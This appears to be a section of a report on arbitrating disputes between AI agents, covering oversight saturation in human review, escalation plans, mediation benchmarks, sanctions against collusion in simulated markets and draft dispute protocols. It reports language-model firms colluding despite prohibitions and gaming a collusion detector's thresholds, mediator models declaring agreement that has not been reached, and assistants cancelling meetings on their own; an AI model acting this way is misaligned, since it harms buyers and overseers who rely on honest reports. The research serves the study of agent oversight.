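| Crashing into an opponent | 1.5 metres per second, measured along the line between the robots |
| Dribbling too far | 1 metre |
| Standing too close to the ball at an opponent's free kick | 0.5 metres |

When two robots crash, the faster one commits the foul, but if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres per second, both do. A team gets a yellow card for every third foul and must play with one fewer robot for 120 seconds of playing time. The rule changes that the league lists for 2026 do not affect these limits.

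The human referee decides whether a robot pushed an opponent or held the ball deliberately, and whether a team behaved unsportingly. When the automatic referee reports a possible goal, the game halts and the human decides whether to award it. The human can override any automatic decision, but can change their own rulings on the facts of play only until the game restarts.

A match can have several automatic referees that vote, but they all depend on the league's shared cameras. If the vision system loses track of the ball, the referees may all make the same mistake, as models on a panel can. The league reduces this risk by assigning a "vision expert" to monitor the system during the match and report problems to the referee immediately. An arbiter for agents could have a person check the shared log or clock instead of adding another model that reads the same data.

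The division of labour suits agents well, but a platform where thousands of agents trade all day could not provide nearly as many officials as RoboCup does. Each RoboCup match has four neutral officials for two halves of five minutes.

### How many cases a person can judge

Suppose a platform handles 10,000 interactions between agents a day, and 1% of them lead to disputes. Code and models settle 80 of those 100 disputes and escalate the other 20 to a person. At 15 minutes each, the 20 cases take five hours, which is a reasonable day's work for one person.

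The work quickly becomes unmanageable as these rates rise. If traffic doubles and the share of disputes rises to 2%, the cases take 20 hours a day. If the platform keeps its original traffic but escalates 68% of disputes, the share of split votes on Kohli's panel, the cases take 17 hours. Cost is another limit. If the person's time costs $40 an hour, each ruling costs $10, so the platform would lose less by paying a $5 claim. But if it always paid, agents would soon learn to make false claims for $5.

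*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. An overworked reviewer may keep up with the queue by paying less attention to each case, so the number of completed reviews looks normal.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that people's attention can fall sharply when they review many requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. To test whether people read the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17%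 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

A person would also have added little as a second check, since the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

These results warrant some caution. Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. Deciding a dispute also differs from answering a quick request for permission. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, which may be because people think harder about larger questions or because a plan gives them more to dislike than a single command.

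People review badly when the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An arbiter that escalates a case should therefore describe the consequences of each possible ruling, such as "the hotel keeps $300 and the traveller has no room", instead of just attaching the log.

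Asking people to review fewer cases also helps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that each unnecessary request makes the reviewer more likely to approve a harmful one later. Its results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but they are consistent with the decline in Anthropic's study. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions. The report also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. An agent that expects to lose a dispute might file dozens of trivial complaints first, so an arbiter should limit how many cases one party can send to a person.

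The platform can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases are more complex. It also suggests moving reviewers between tasks and dividing long or risky work among several people. The platform could add test cases with known answers, as Anthropic did, since a reviewer can spend a long time on a case and still misjudge it.

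### When the person does not answer

Escalation can also fail when the person is asleep, in a meeting or unaware of the request. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Their research group used software assistants, each called Friday, to arrange meetings. Each assistant learned from past choices when to act alone and when to ask its user.

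At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer, and other people wasted time turning up for meetings because one user had not replied. The researchers then had the assistants act by themselves after five minutes. This improved matters, but one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times because it was correctly following a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

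Scerri and colleagues concluded that the assistants needed a plan with several steps. They wrote these plans as strings of letters, with H for asking the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements to gain time. H(5)A means asking the human, waiting five minutes and then letting the agent decide. HDHA means asking, postponing the meeting, asking again, and letting the agent decide only if there is still no answer. To compare plans, they considered how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely each was to respond by a given time, how much harm waiting would do, and the drawbacks and benefits of postponing.

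An arbiter can use the same method. Suppose a person's ruling is worth $100 to the parties on average and a program's is worth $60, and each minute without a ruling costs $2. The person has a 60% chance of answering after five minutes, a 30% chance of answering after an hour, and a 10% chance of not answering during the eight-hour working day. The arbiter can also pay $20 to freeze the dispute, which stops further losses.

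| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| The program rules at once | $60 |
| Wait for the person all day | −$48 |
| Wait five minutes, then let the program rule | $74 |
| Wait five minutes, freeze the dispute for up to an hour, then let the program rule | $78 |

Waiting all day is by far the worst plan, because the 10% chance of no answer at all would cost $960. In the last plan, the person's ruling is worth $90 if it comes after five minutes and $70 if it comes after the freeze. If nobody answers, the program's ruling is worth $30:

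0.6 × $90 + 0.3 × $70 + 0.1 × $30 = $78

The freeze is worthwhile only if it costs less than $30. If it costs more, the arbiter should let the program rule after five minutes. The best plan also changes if the program's rulings are much worse than the person's, as they were when Friday cancelled the research meeting.

Scerri and colleagues used their method to control the assistants around the clock for several months. They reported that it made sensible decisions, although they were assessing their own system. They also let users forbid an assistant from taking particular actions, even when it calculated that those actions were best. An arbiter needs a similar limit on what the program can do when nobody answers. For example, the limit might let the program hold a payment overnight, but not release the money to someone who could disappear with it by morning.

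## Choosing and applying the intervention

Holding a disputed payment overnight does little harm and is easy to undo. Other interventions do more harm or are harder to undo, so the arbiter has to consider how much harm each would do even if the ruling is right, and what could be restored if it turns out to be wrong.

### From a notice to removal

The table lists the main interventions, roughly from mildest to strongest.

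| Intervention | Main cost | Can the arbiter undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the arbiter has seen a problem | Almost nothing, but agents may learn to ignore frequent notices | Yes, though agents now know what the arbiter watches |
| Request for reasons | The agents' time, and sometimes private information | Yes, except for anything an agent has disclosed |
| Proposed compromise | Several rounds of talks | Either party can refuse it |
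| Pause | Lost work for every paused agent | It can lift the pause but not recover the time |
| Imposed outcome | The losing party gives up something it may have been entitled to | Usually, until someone acts on the outcome |
| Reversal of an action | Work that others have since built on the action | Only if the system kept both versions |
| Fine | Money, sometimes from a principal who did nothing wrong | Yes, with a refund |
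| Suspension | All the agent's work for a period, including work unrelated to the dispute | It can end the suspension early, but lost business is gone |
| Removal | All the agent's future work | Only if someone kept its memory and settings |

A harsher intervention is sometimes easier to undo. A fine is harsher than a pause, but the arbiter can refund it with interest, while a paused agent may miss the last seat on a flight. If the evidence is weak, the arbiter can hold the fine in escrow until the appeal period ends.

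Reversing an action can harm agents outside the dispute. If the arbiter restores the old version of a shared file, a program that another agent wrote for the new version may stop working. The arbiter should therefore check the log for later work that depends on an action before reversing it.

Each intervention also has its own threshold. In the earlier example of two agents changing the same customer records, a clash would cost $1,000, and a $40 pause would prevent 80% of the damage. Suppose the arbiter could also send a notice, which costs $1 and prevents 10%, or remove one agent, which costs $300 and prevents all of it. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, including any damage it fails to prevent:

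| Risk of harm | Do nothing | Notice | Pause | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 | $28 | $46 | $300 |
| 10% | $100 | $91 | $60 | $300 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $901 | $240 | $300 |

A notice is the cheapest choice when the risk of harm is between 1% and about 5.6%, and a pause is cheapest above that. Removal is never the cheapest response to this one dispute, even when harm is certain. But if the agent were sure to cause a second clash like the first, removing it at the start would be cheaper than pausing it twice, which would cost $480 in total.

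If the damage builds slowly, the arbiter can also start with a notice and move to a pause if the notice fails.

### Settlements that come too soon

Proposing a compromise is an attractive step before imposing an outcome because it leaves the decision to the parties. However, a mediator may declare success before it has addressed their disagreement.

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "short-cut resolution". They took 972 real disputes from Chinese books on mediation and used language models to reconstruct them as dialogues. They then tested models as mediators on some of these cases, with other models playing the parties and a limit of 20 turns. After each of the mediator's turns, another model judged whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or reached a resolution.

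In one case, two large cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog and then bit and scratched her. She wanted Mr Li, the cats' owner, to pay all her medical costs. One mediator took 14 turns to get them both to agree that he would pay part of the costs. Another finished in 12 turns by announcing that they had both agreed to compromise, although Mr Li still said he would accept only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs covered fairly. The judging model gave both mediations full marks.

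Wei and colleagues' own measure did distinguish between them. It tracks each party's position on a scale from 0, for denying all responsibility, to 3, for explicitly accepting a resolution. The score for a case is the average change from each party's first position to its last. In the longer mediation, both parties moved from 0 to 3:

(3 + 3) / 2 = 3

The shorter mediation scored 1.5. Mr Li's last recorded position was 1 and Mrs Qiu's was 2, which gives that score if both started at 0.

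A mediator trained to reach agreements may learn to reach them without changing the parties' positions much. Wei and colleagues' trained model resolved 90.7% of its cases, more than any other model, but moved the parties by an average of 0.99 points. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that received advice from another model resolved 76.7% of cases but moved the parties by 1.09 points. Wei and colleagues attribute their model's smaller effect on positions to its training, which rewarded progress towards a resolution but did not directly reward changes in the parties' positions.

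The new measure also agreed fairly well with eight experienced human mediators' judgements of whether a case had been settled, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.58 when the researchers compared only rankings, narrowly missing statistical significance.

Even the better settlement between Mrs Qiu and Mr Li covered only "part of the medical costs", without giving an amount. Two neighbours might agree on the amount later, but a payment program could not carry out the settlement without one. Before an arbiter closes a case between agents, it should list each party's claims and check that every claim is granted, rejected or withdrawn in the settlement. It should also require terms that code can check, such as an amount and a date.

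### How the parties' conduct affects mediation

Whether mediation is worth trying depends partly on how the parties behave. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, using a system called AgentMediation and 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The records leave out the mediation, so language models play the mediator and the parties. The mediator hears the parties, drafts a solution and lets them bargain over it for up to five rounds. It then presents a final version, and the mediation succeeds only if every party accepts.

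The researchers assigned the parties one of five styles from a standard model of how people handle conflict. Competing parties put their own interests first, and accommodating parties put the other side's first. Collaborating parties look for a solution that serves everyone, compromising parties aim for the middle, and avoiding parties withdraw. The table shows how often mediation succeeded when one party or all parties had each style, with DeepSeek-V3 playing every role:

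| Style | One party | All parties |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

A single competing party made most mediations fail. With another model, GLM-4-Plus, one competing party reduced the success rate from 71% to 42%.

Competition lowered success even more when resources were scarce. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of 100 sampled disputes to add or strengthen a conflict over resources. This reduced the success rate from 92% to 55% when the parties had no assigned styles. In the rewritten disputes, the rate was 1% when all the parties were assigned to compete and 90% when they were assigned to collaborate. An arbiter that sees two agents competing hard for the same processor should therefore set a short limit on mediation and have a ruling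 ready.

Some parties became more flexible when the researchers let them change style during the talks. The success rate for avoiding parties rose from 36% to 85% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 45% to 64% with GLM-4-Plus. For competing parties, it rose only from 8% to 9% with DeepSeek-V3, but from 18% to 44% with GLM-4-Plus. How long to keep working with a stubborn agent may therefore depend on the model it runs on.

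A high success rate can also hide dissatisfaction. When all parties were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties' average satisfaction was 53 out of 100, slightly lower than with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which parties accept an agreement that does not meet their needs. The evidence for it is modest, since accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied than parties with no assigned style when the model was GLM-4-Plus, and human experts often disagreed when they rated satisfaction themselves. Still, an agent told to be agreeable could easily concede something its principal needs. To prevent this, the arbiter can check a settlement against the principal's recorded limits, if it has them.

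Both ProMediConv and AgentMediation model human legal disputes, so their success rates may not carry over to disputes between AI agents. Agents would argue about quotas and late deliveries, and an agent's refusal to compromise might come from its principal's instructions rather than anger. AgentMediation also has no condition without a mediator, so its results show when mediated talks tend to fail but not how much the mediator helped.

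### Graded sanctions in a simulated market

Mediation cannot help when both agents accept an arrangement that harms someone else. *Institutional AI* tested graded sanctions in this situation, using a repeated market with two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, each firm chose how much of products A and B to make, up to 100 units in total, and each product's price fell as more of it reached the market.

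The market came from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other had the reverse costs. The firms in that experiment could not communicate, but they soon divided the market. Each made mostly the product that cost it less to make, often about 80 units of it and 5 of the other.

*Institutional AI* compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, their prompts prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them, but nothing enforced the prohibition. In the third, a detector looked for signs of collusion and an enforcer applied sanctions.

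The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model competed against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, for six configurations in total. They ran each configuration 15 times per condition, giving 90 runs per condition.

The detector was ordinary code and looked for four signals:

- The firms changed their output sharply in the same direction in the same round.
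- Their outputs stayed unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominated the market for a product.
- A firm concentrated on one product.

The third signal uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The fourth uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by the mean of those two outputs. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one.

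When the detector found enough evidence, the enforcer could move a firm through the following states. A public file set out the permitted moves in advance.

| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Not needed |
| Warning | A public notice, with no financial penalty | The warning expires |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | The firm stops showing signs of collusion or uses a credit |
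| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement and could spend it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lost value over time. The enforcer gave no relief while the market was still too concentrated (an index above 0.65).

The researchers compared the two statistics with the levels that economic theory predicts for competing firms. They sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's coefficient of variation was more than 2.5 times the competitive level.

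| | No governance | Written prohibition | Detector and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written prohibition had little effect on average, but this varied between models. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when two copies of Grok-4 Fast competed, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In a related pricing experiment, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when prompted not to.

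Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If they had made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would have been about 3%. But no run in any condition reached tier 0, so the sanctions reduced the signs of collusion without eliminating them.

The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. The average of almost five fines per run suggests that many firms changed their behaviour only after paying or did not change it at all. One GPT-5 Mini firm was still on the 100% penalty rate in round 25. It had already paid $3,028.20 in fines and had no recent clean rounds.

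The enforcer suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. This caution made sense in a market with two firms, where suspending one gives the other a temporary monopoly in both products. That hurts buyers and may reward a firm that was also colluding.

### When a sanction is large enough to deter

*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for deterrence. Let p be the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S the expected cost of that sanction, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if:

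pS ≥ Δπ

This example uses the demand and cost figures from Lin and colleagues' experiment. The price of each product is $100 minus half the total number of units made of it. If two firms competed, each would make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, earning about $1,444 a round. If each made only its cheaper product, it would make 60 units, sell them for $70 each and earn $1,800. Colluding is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm.

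The table shows how likely a fine would have to be to cancel out one round's gain, if the firm faced a single fine and no other sanction:

| Fine | Cost to the firm | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of profit | $630 | 56% |
| 75% of profit | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% of profit | $1,800 | 20% |

The condition is easy to misuse because collusion can continue for several rounds before a sanction arrives. After five rounds, the firm has gained about $1,778, so even a fine of $1,800 would outweigh the gain only if it were almost certain to be imposed. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and it cost the firm nothing because every firm had to receive a warning before a fine. Repeated fines could still make S large enough, but an arbiter that imposes only one fine should base it on the whole period of collusion.

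Under a 100% fine, the firm earns nothing that round whether it colludes or competes, so only the hope of relief in later rounds gives it a reason to change. A fine based on the extra profit from collusion would leave the firm with what it would have earned by competing, but the arbiter would have to estimate that amount.

As with random checks, the penalty also has to matter to the agent or its principal. If a language model has instructions to maximise sales and the fine comes out of an account it cannot see, the fine may not change its behaviour.

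### Whether the collusion score measured collusion

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the same market statistics helped trigger the sanctions and measure their success. A firm could escape fines by making more of its second product, which would also lower its collusion score whether or not buyers paid less.

Suppose each firm in the worked example makes 30 units of A and 30 of B. The total for each product is 60 units, the same as a monopolist with the lower cost would make, and the price is $70 instead of the competitive $63. Each firm earns $1,500, which is $56 more than it would by competing. However, the market shares are equal and neither firm specialises, so the run would be in tier 0. The detector might flag the firms' outputs as too similar, but the score would show no collusion.

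The notices also included advice for improving scores, which was to "diversify across commodities" and avoid lasting specialisation. The written prohibition also banned specialisation, but it never changed, while the notices updated each firm on its status every round. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this feedback rather than the fines. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would have separated the two effects.

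Thresholds create another loophole. With two firms, one can hold about 77% of a product's market at an index of 0.65. At the costs in the worked example, this is 21% above the competitive level, enough for the run to count as moderate collusion, but the index alone would not prevent the enforcer from granting relief. The researchers acknowledge that firms could exploit fixed thresholds. Their published example notices name the patterns under review but not the exact limits, so the experiment did little to test whether firms would do this.

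A market with two firms also makes an arbiter's job unusually easy. Each firm has only one possible partner in collusion, and its output is easy to compare with the other's. With ten firms, three might collude while the rest competed, and the arbiter would have to work out which three. The researchers list larger markets and direct communication between firms for further testing.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by testing whether agents enforce a cartel, instead of inferring one from market outcomes. An arbiter might similarly check whether other sellers punish one that cuts its price. High prices without such punishment could have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage.

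In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) measured prices directly. Two sellers, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for 300 rounds without communicating. With no intervention and a prompt that emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profits, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. With another version of the prompt, which pointed out that undercutting a competitor could increase sales, only 29% did.

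Garra then tested three interventions. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level calculated for the larger market.

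These results support the view that incentives work better than instructions, though they come from one inexpensive model, and Garra calls them preliminary. They also suggest that an arbiter running a marketplace could invite another seller instead of punishing the existing ones, an option missing from the usual range of interventions. The arbiter would not need to prove who had colluded, but the new competition could push prices low enough to drive out honest sellers.

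The damages in Garra's experiment follow a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, which distinguishes them from fixed fines. If the fine is $500 whether sellers overcharge by $1 or $10, sellers who risk it have no reason to keep the overcharge small. In Harrington's model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while fixed fines alone do not change it. The fines in *Institutional AI* fall between the two, because they rise with a firm's total profit, including the part it would have earned by competing.

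### What removal leaves behind

Removing an agent may not end the harmful behaviour, because the agents that remain may continue it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents learned to collude while they were rewarded for it, and they continued after the reward stopped, even when told that it had. When the researchers replaced one agent, the remaining partner kept its collusive behaviour. If the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that partner, even when the new agent ran on a different model.

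Wiping all of the agents' memory ended the collusion, but wiping only part of it often did not. A complete wipe is a severe intervention because an agent that has spent months learning which suppliers deliver on time would lose that knowledge along with its habit of colluding. The arbiter should keep a sealed copy of the memory in case the ruling was wrong.

Before it removes anyone, the arbiter should also look for the incentive that rewarded the behaviour. If it removed C from the processor queue but left the promotion rule in place, A could trade promotions with C's replacement. Taking away the power to promote would be less disruptive than removing an agent, and the arbiter could restore it later.

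## Limiting the arbiter's discretion

An arbiter that can fine an agent or take away its powers needs limits of its own. The parties usually find it easier to agree on those limits before a dispute, while neither knows which side it will be on.

### What the parties can fix in advance

Suppose a clothing shop's agent orders a logo for $800 from a designer's agent. The two businesses could settle all of the following before the work begins:

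| Limit | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the arbiter may hear | Disputes over this order only | The arbiter rules on the designer's other work too |
| Standard of proof | A refund if the logo more likely than not fails the brief | Two arbiters read the evidence the same way but rule differently |
| Permitted remedies | Pay the designer, refund the shop or split the money | The arbiter bans the designer from the platform |
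| Deadlines | One day for evidence, four hours for the ruling | One side stalls |
| Outcome if the ruling is late | The money stays in escrow and another arbiter takes over | Delay decides the case |
| Written reasons | A paragraph that names the failed criterion and the evidence | The loser cannot tell what to challenge |
| Use of past rulings | Follow rulings on similar orders or explain the difference | The same facts lead to different results |
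| Appeal | One, to a different panel | A mistake stands |

The enforcer in the simulated market had limits like these, since a public file listed every move it could make.

People often leave the standard of proof vague, but the parties can work it out from the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the logo fails the brief. If a wrongful refund costs A and a wrongful payment costs B, a refund is the better ruling when:

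(1 − p)A < pB

p > A / (A + B)

An arbiter with several remedies needs several standards of proof, because the losses from each kind of mistake depend on the remedy. In a dispute over money alone, either mistake gives $800 to the wrong party, so A equals B and the standard is 50%. But if wrongly removing the designer's agent from the platform would cost the designer $6,000 in lost business, and wrongly keeping it would cost future clients $2,000, the arbiter should be at least 75% sure before removing it.

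### An $800 dispute under a draft protocol

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*; Stone, 2026) sets most of these limits for trade between agents. Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI published the first version in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts while people develop internet standards. He replaced it on September 4 with a second version, which expires on March 8, 2027.

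Both versions are one company's proposal. The IETF's status page lists Stone's draft as an individual document with no route to publication as a standard. Stone credits much of the design to a brainstorming session among AI agents in the acknowledgements to the second version. He calls for a 90-day trial before anyone uses the protocol for real disputes, but neither version reports results from one.

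The logo order shows how the April version would work. Each business signs an "arbitration mandate" when it puts its agent to work, naming a pool of arbiters, the governing law and the fees. The business can replace the mandate later, but the new one does not apply to orders already under way. The order lists acceptance criteria, including the file format, which code can check, and "matches the brief", which the shop marks as a question for review. The $800 goes into escrow.

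After delivery, the shop has 72 hours to object. If it does nothing, the designer gets the money. The shop's agent can flag a problem, but only a principal or someone they have authorised can file a dispute. Stone's reason is that the contract is between the principals, and the agents merely carry it out. The rule also stops an agent from filing thousands of claims. However, a shop that delegated its purchasing because nobody had time for it may not read the flag within the 72 hours, when it lapses.

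The filing fee is 10% of the order's value, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $100 for orders of this size, so the shop pays $80. The shop must also state what type of claim it is making. Code decides questions of record, such as whether someone altered the log, whether the agent's permission had expired, and whether the timestamps form a possible sequence. Arbiters decide whether the work was good enough, what an ambiguous order meant, and whether work that met the criteria was still unfit for its purpose. A party might mislabel a claim to get the judge it prefers, so the software has to compare the label with the evidence.

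The line between the two types is not always clear. The April version's main list has code decide whether an agent exceeded its authority, but a later table gives that question to the arbiters. Stone dropped the table in September.

The logo claim is about quality, so it goes to a panel of AI arbiters, which has four hours to rule. Orders above $1,000 go to people, who have 24 hours. The panel can refund the shop, pay the designer or split the money. Stone does not set a standard of proof. His voting rules conflict, because three of the five arbiters are enough to hear a case, but overriding the original record takes four votes.

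The table shows the possible results for an $800 order. The shop's figures are net of any part of the fee it loses. For the split, these figures follow Stone's example, in which a buyer that wins 70% of the money loses half its fee.

| Outcome | Shop | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| The shop wins | $800 | $0 |
| The panel splits the money 70/30 | $520 | $240 |
| The shop loses but brought new evidence | −$40 | $800 |
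| The shop loses a frivolous claim | −$80 | $800 |
| The panel is late | $800 | $0 |

The last row assumes the shop also gets its fee back, which Stone does not specify. The arbiters receive another 2% of the order's value, or $16, from the losing side.

Either party can appeal within 12 hours for 1.5 times the original fee, or $120. Five arbiters from another part of the pool hear the appeal, and their ruling is final. A designer who loses on a Friday evening would have to appeal by the next morning. The money may already have been paid out by then, because Stone's steps go straight from the ruling to the payment with no pause for an appeal, even though escrow can last for seven days.

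### What the fees and deadlines reward

The fee is meant to discourage groundless claims. Suppose the shop likes the logo but would rather not pay for it. If it files a frivolous claim and the panel wrongly upholds it with probability q, the shop gains $800 with probability q and loses $80 otherwise. The claim is profitable when:

800q > 80(1 − q)

q > 80/880, or about 9%

The fee works only if the panel wrongly upholds fewer than one in 11 such claims. This threshold is the same for any order between $10 and $1,000 because the fee rises in proportion to the order's value. The shop might also keep using the logo after a refund, since the panel can rule only on the money.

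Delay makes a groundless claim much more attractive, because a late panel means an automatic refund. Suppose the panel wrongly upholds only 5% of frivolous claims. If it always ruled on time, the shop would lose $36 on average:

0.05 × $800 − 0.95 × $80 = −$36

But if the panel is late in 5% of cases, the shop makes a small profit:

0.05 × $800 + 0.95 × (−$36) = $5.80

The claim becomes profitable once the panel is late more than about 4.3% of the time. In his plan for the trial, Stone treats lateness as a problem only when it exceeds 5%. A panel could therefore meet his target while false claims were still profitable, even if the shop did nothing to slow it down. A shop could also try to delay the panel by submitting the maximum of 20 files shortly before the ruling was due.

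The September version largely removes this incentive. Stone now recommends that the money stay in escrow while a new panel takes over, so nobody can win by overwhelming the arbiters. The designer still has to wait, but at an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting a day for $800 costs about 22 cents. A designer who needs the money for rent would lose more, and might accept a poor settlement to get paid.

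The change is incomplete. The table of limits in the September version still lists "refund-to-buyer" as the result of a late ruling, so a developer who followed it would recreate the old incentive. Parties can also choose a refund, or payment to the seller, as their default instead. Since each principal signs its own mandate, the shop and the designer could choose different defaults, and Stone does not explain which would apply.

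Another of Stone's safeguards might shut out small businesses. To prevent harassment, he suggests capping each principal's disputes at 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. If the cap is applied literally, the shop would need 200 transactions in a month before it could file one claim. The rule would suit a large marketplace, but a shop that orders one logo a year would have no remedy.

The appeal fee seems less likely to deter honest parties. A designer who has lost $800 and would forfeit the full $120 fee after a second defeat should appeal if the chance of winning is above 13%. If the designer would forfeit only half the fee, the threshold falls to 7%.

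### Internet Court's fixed question

Internet Court limits its arbiters mainly by making them answer one question that the parties wrote beforehand. Twenty-seven companies launched the court on July 10, 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Its juries consist of AI models on a blockchain network called GenLayer. In its documentation, GenLayer presents adjudication as the function that existing agent commerce systems lack.

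The instructions for agents in Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) date from March, when the service ran on a test network with play money, so details may have changed. Party A writes a claim, guidelines for the jury and limits on the evidence, then puts money into escrow. Party B can accept or decline. Later, each side proposes a winner. If they agree, the winner can collect the money without a jury. If they disagree, either party can start a dispute.

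The claim has to be specific. The instructions recommend wording like "the API integration was functional and met all 12 test cases by the deadline" and warn against "the work was good". Each party can submit evidence once, in plain text, with no files or links. This prevents a party from overwhelming the jury with documents, but it would work badly for the logo, because the jury would have to judge a picture from two written descriptions.

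The jury can find for A, find for B, or declare the result undetermined. If it finds for either party, that party takes all the money. A also gets the money if the result is undetermined, even though the sample guidelines describe this as a result in which neither party prevails.

This may be reasonable when A is only getting its own deposit back. But if A is the shop and already has the logo, unclear evidence means it pays nothing. If A is the designer and deposited $800 to guarantee good work, unclear evidence favours the designer. Who has to prove its case therefore depends on who creates the agreement. Before accepting, B should check whether the guidelines advise preferring "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous.

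Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* describes a jury of five participants whom the network picks at random, each running a different model. One proposes a decision and the others vote without seeing one another's votes. If they reach a consensus, anyone who disagrees has 30 minutes to challenge the result by paying a bond. If someone does, the jury grows to 11, and it can keep growing until it reaches a consensus that nobody challenges.

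| | ADRP, for orders up to $1,000 | Internet Court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a dispute | A principal or its delegate | Either party's account, which an agent can operate |
| What the arbiter decides | Whether the work met the criteria or was fit for its purpose | Whether a claim written in advance is true |
| Possible results | Refund, payment or a split | Everything to A or everything to B |
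| Unclear evidence | Left to the panel | A gets the money |
| Appeal | One, within 12 hours | Repeated challenges, each within 30 minutes |

Internet Court's designers base the larger juries on a theorem by Nicolas de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. The theorem shows that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Lindsay Lin, of the investment firm Dragonfly, told Forbes Hrvatska that many language models may make the same errors.

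Kohli's formula, with the correlation he measured, equates a jury of five models to about 1.95 independent votes and a jury of 11 to about 2.24. The correlation may differ for disputes, but a party that wrongly loses before five models should not expect 11 similar ones to correct the mistake.

The service was still in beta when Forbes Hrvatska described it. Albert Castellana, who runs the company that developed GenLayer, said that the network made 20,000 to 25,000 decisions a day. The figure doesn't measure how many of those decisions were correct. One user, the social platform Collective Memory, asks the network whether disputed images are authentic.

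The American Arbitration Association gives people more control. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the association's AI Arbitrator, which started with documents-only construction disputes. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties comment on the summaries before it drafts a ruling. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and can change it. The association's rules for its online platform set out the authority of the AI and the human arbitrator, and let the parties agree to pause a case for up to 30 days.

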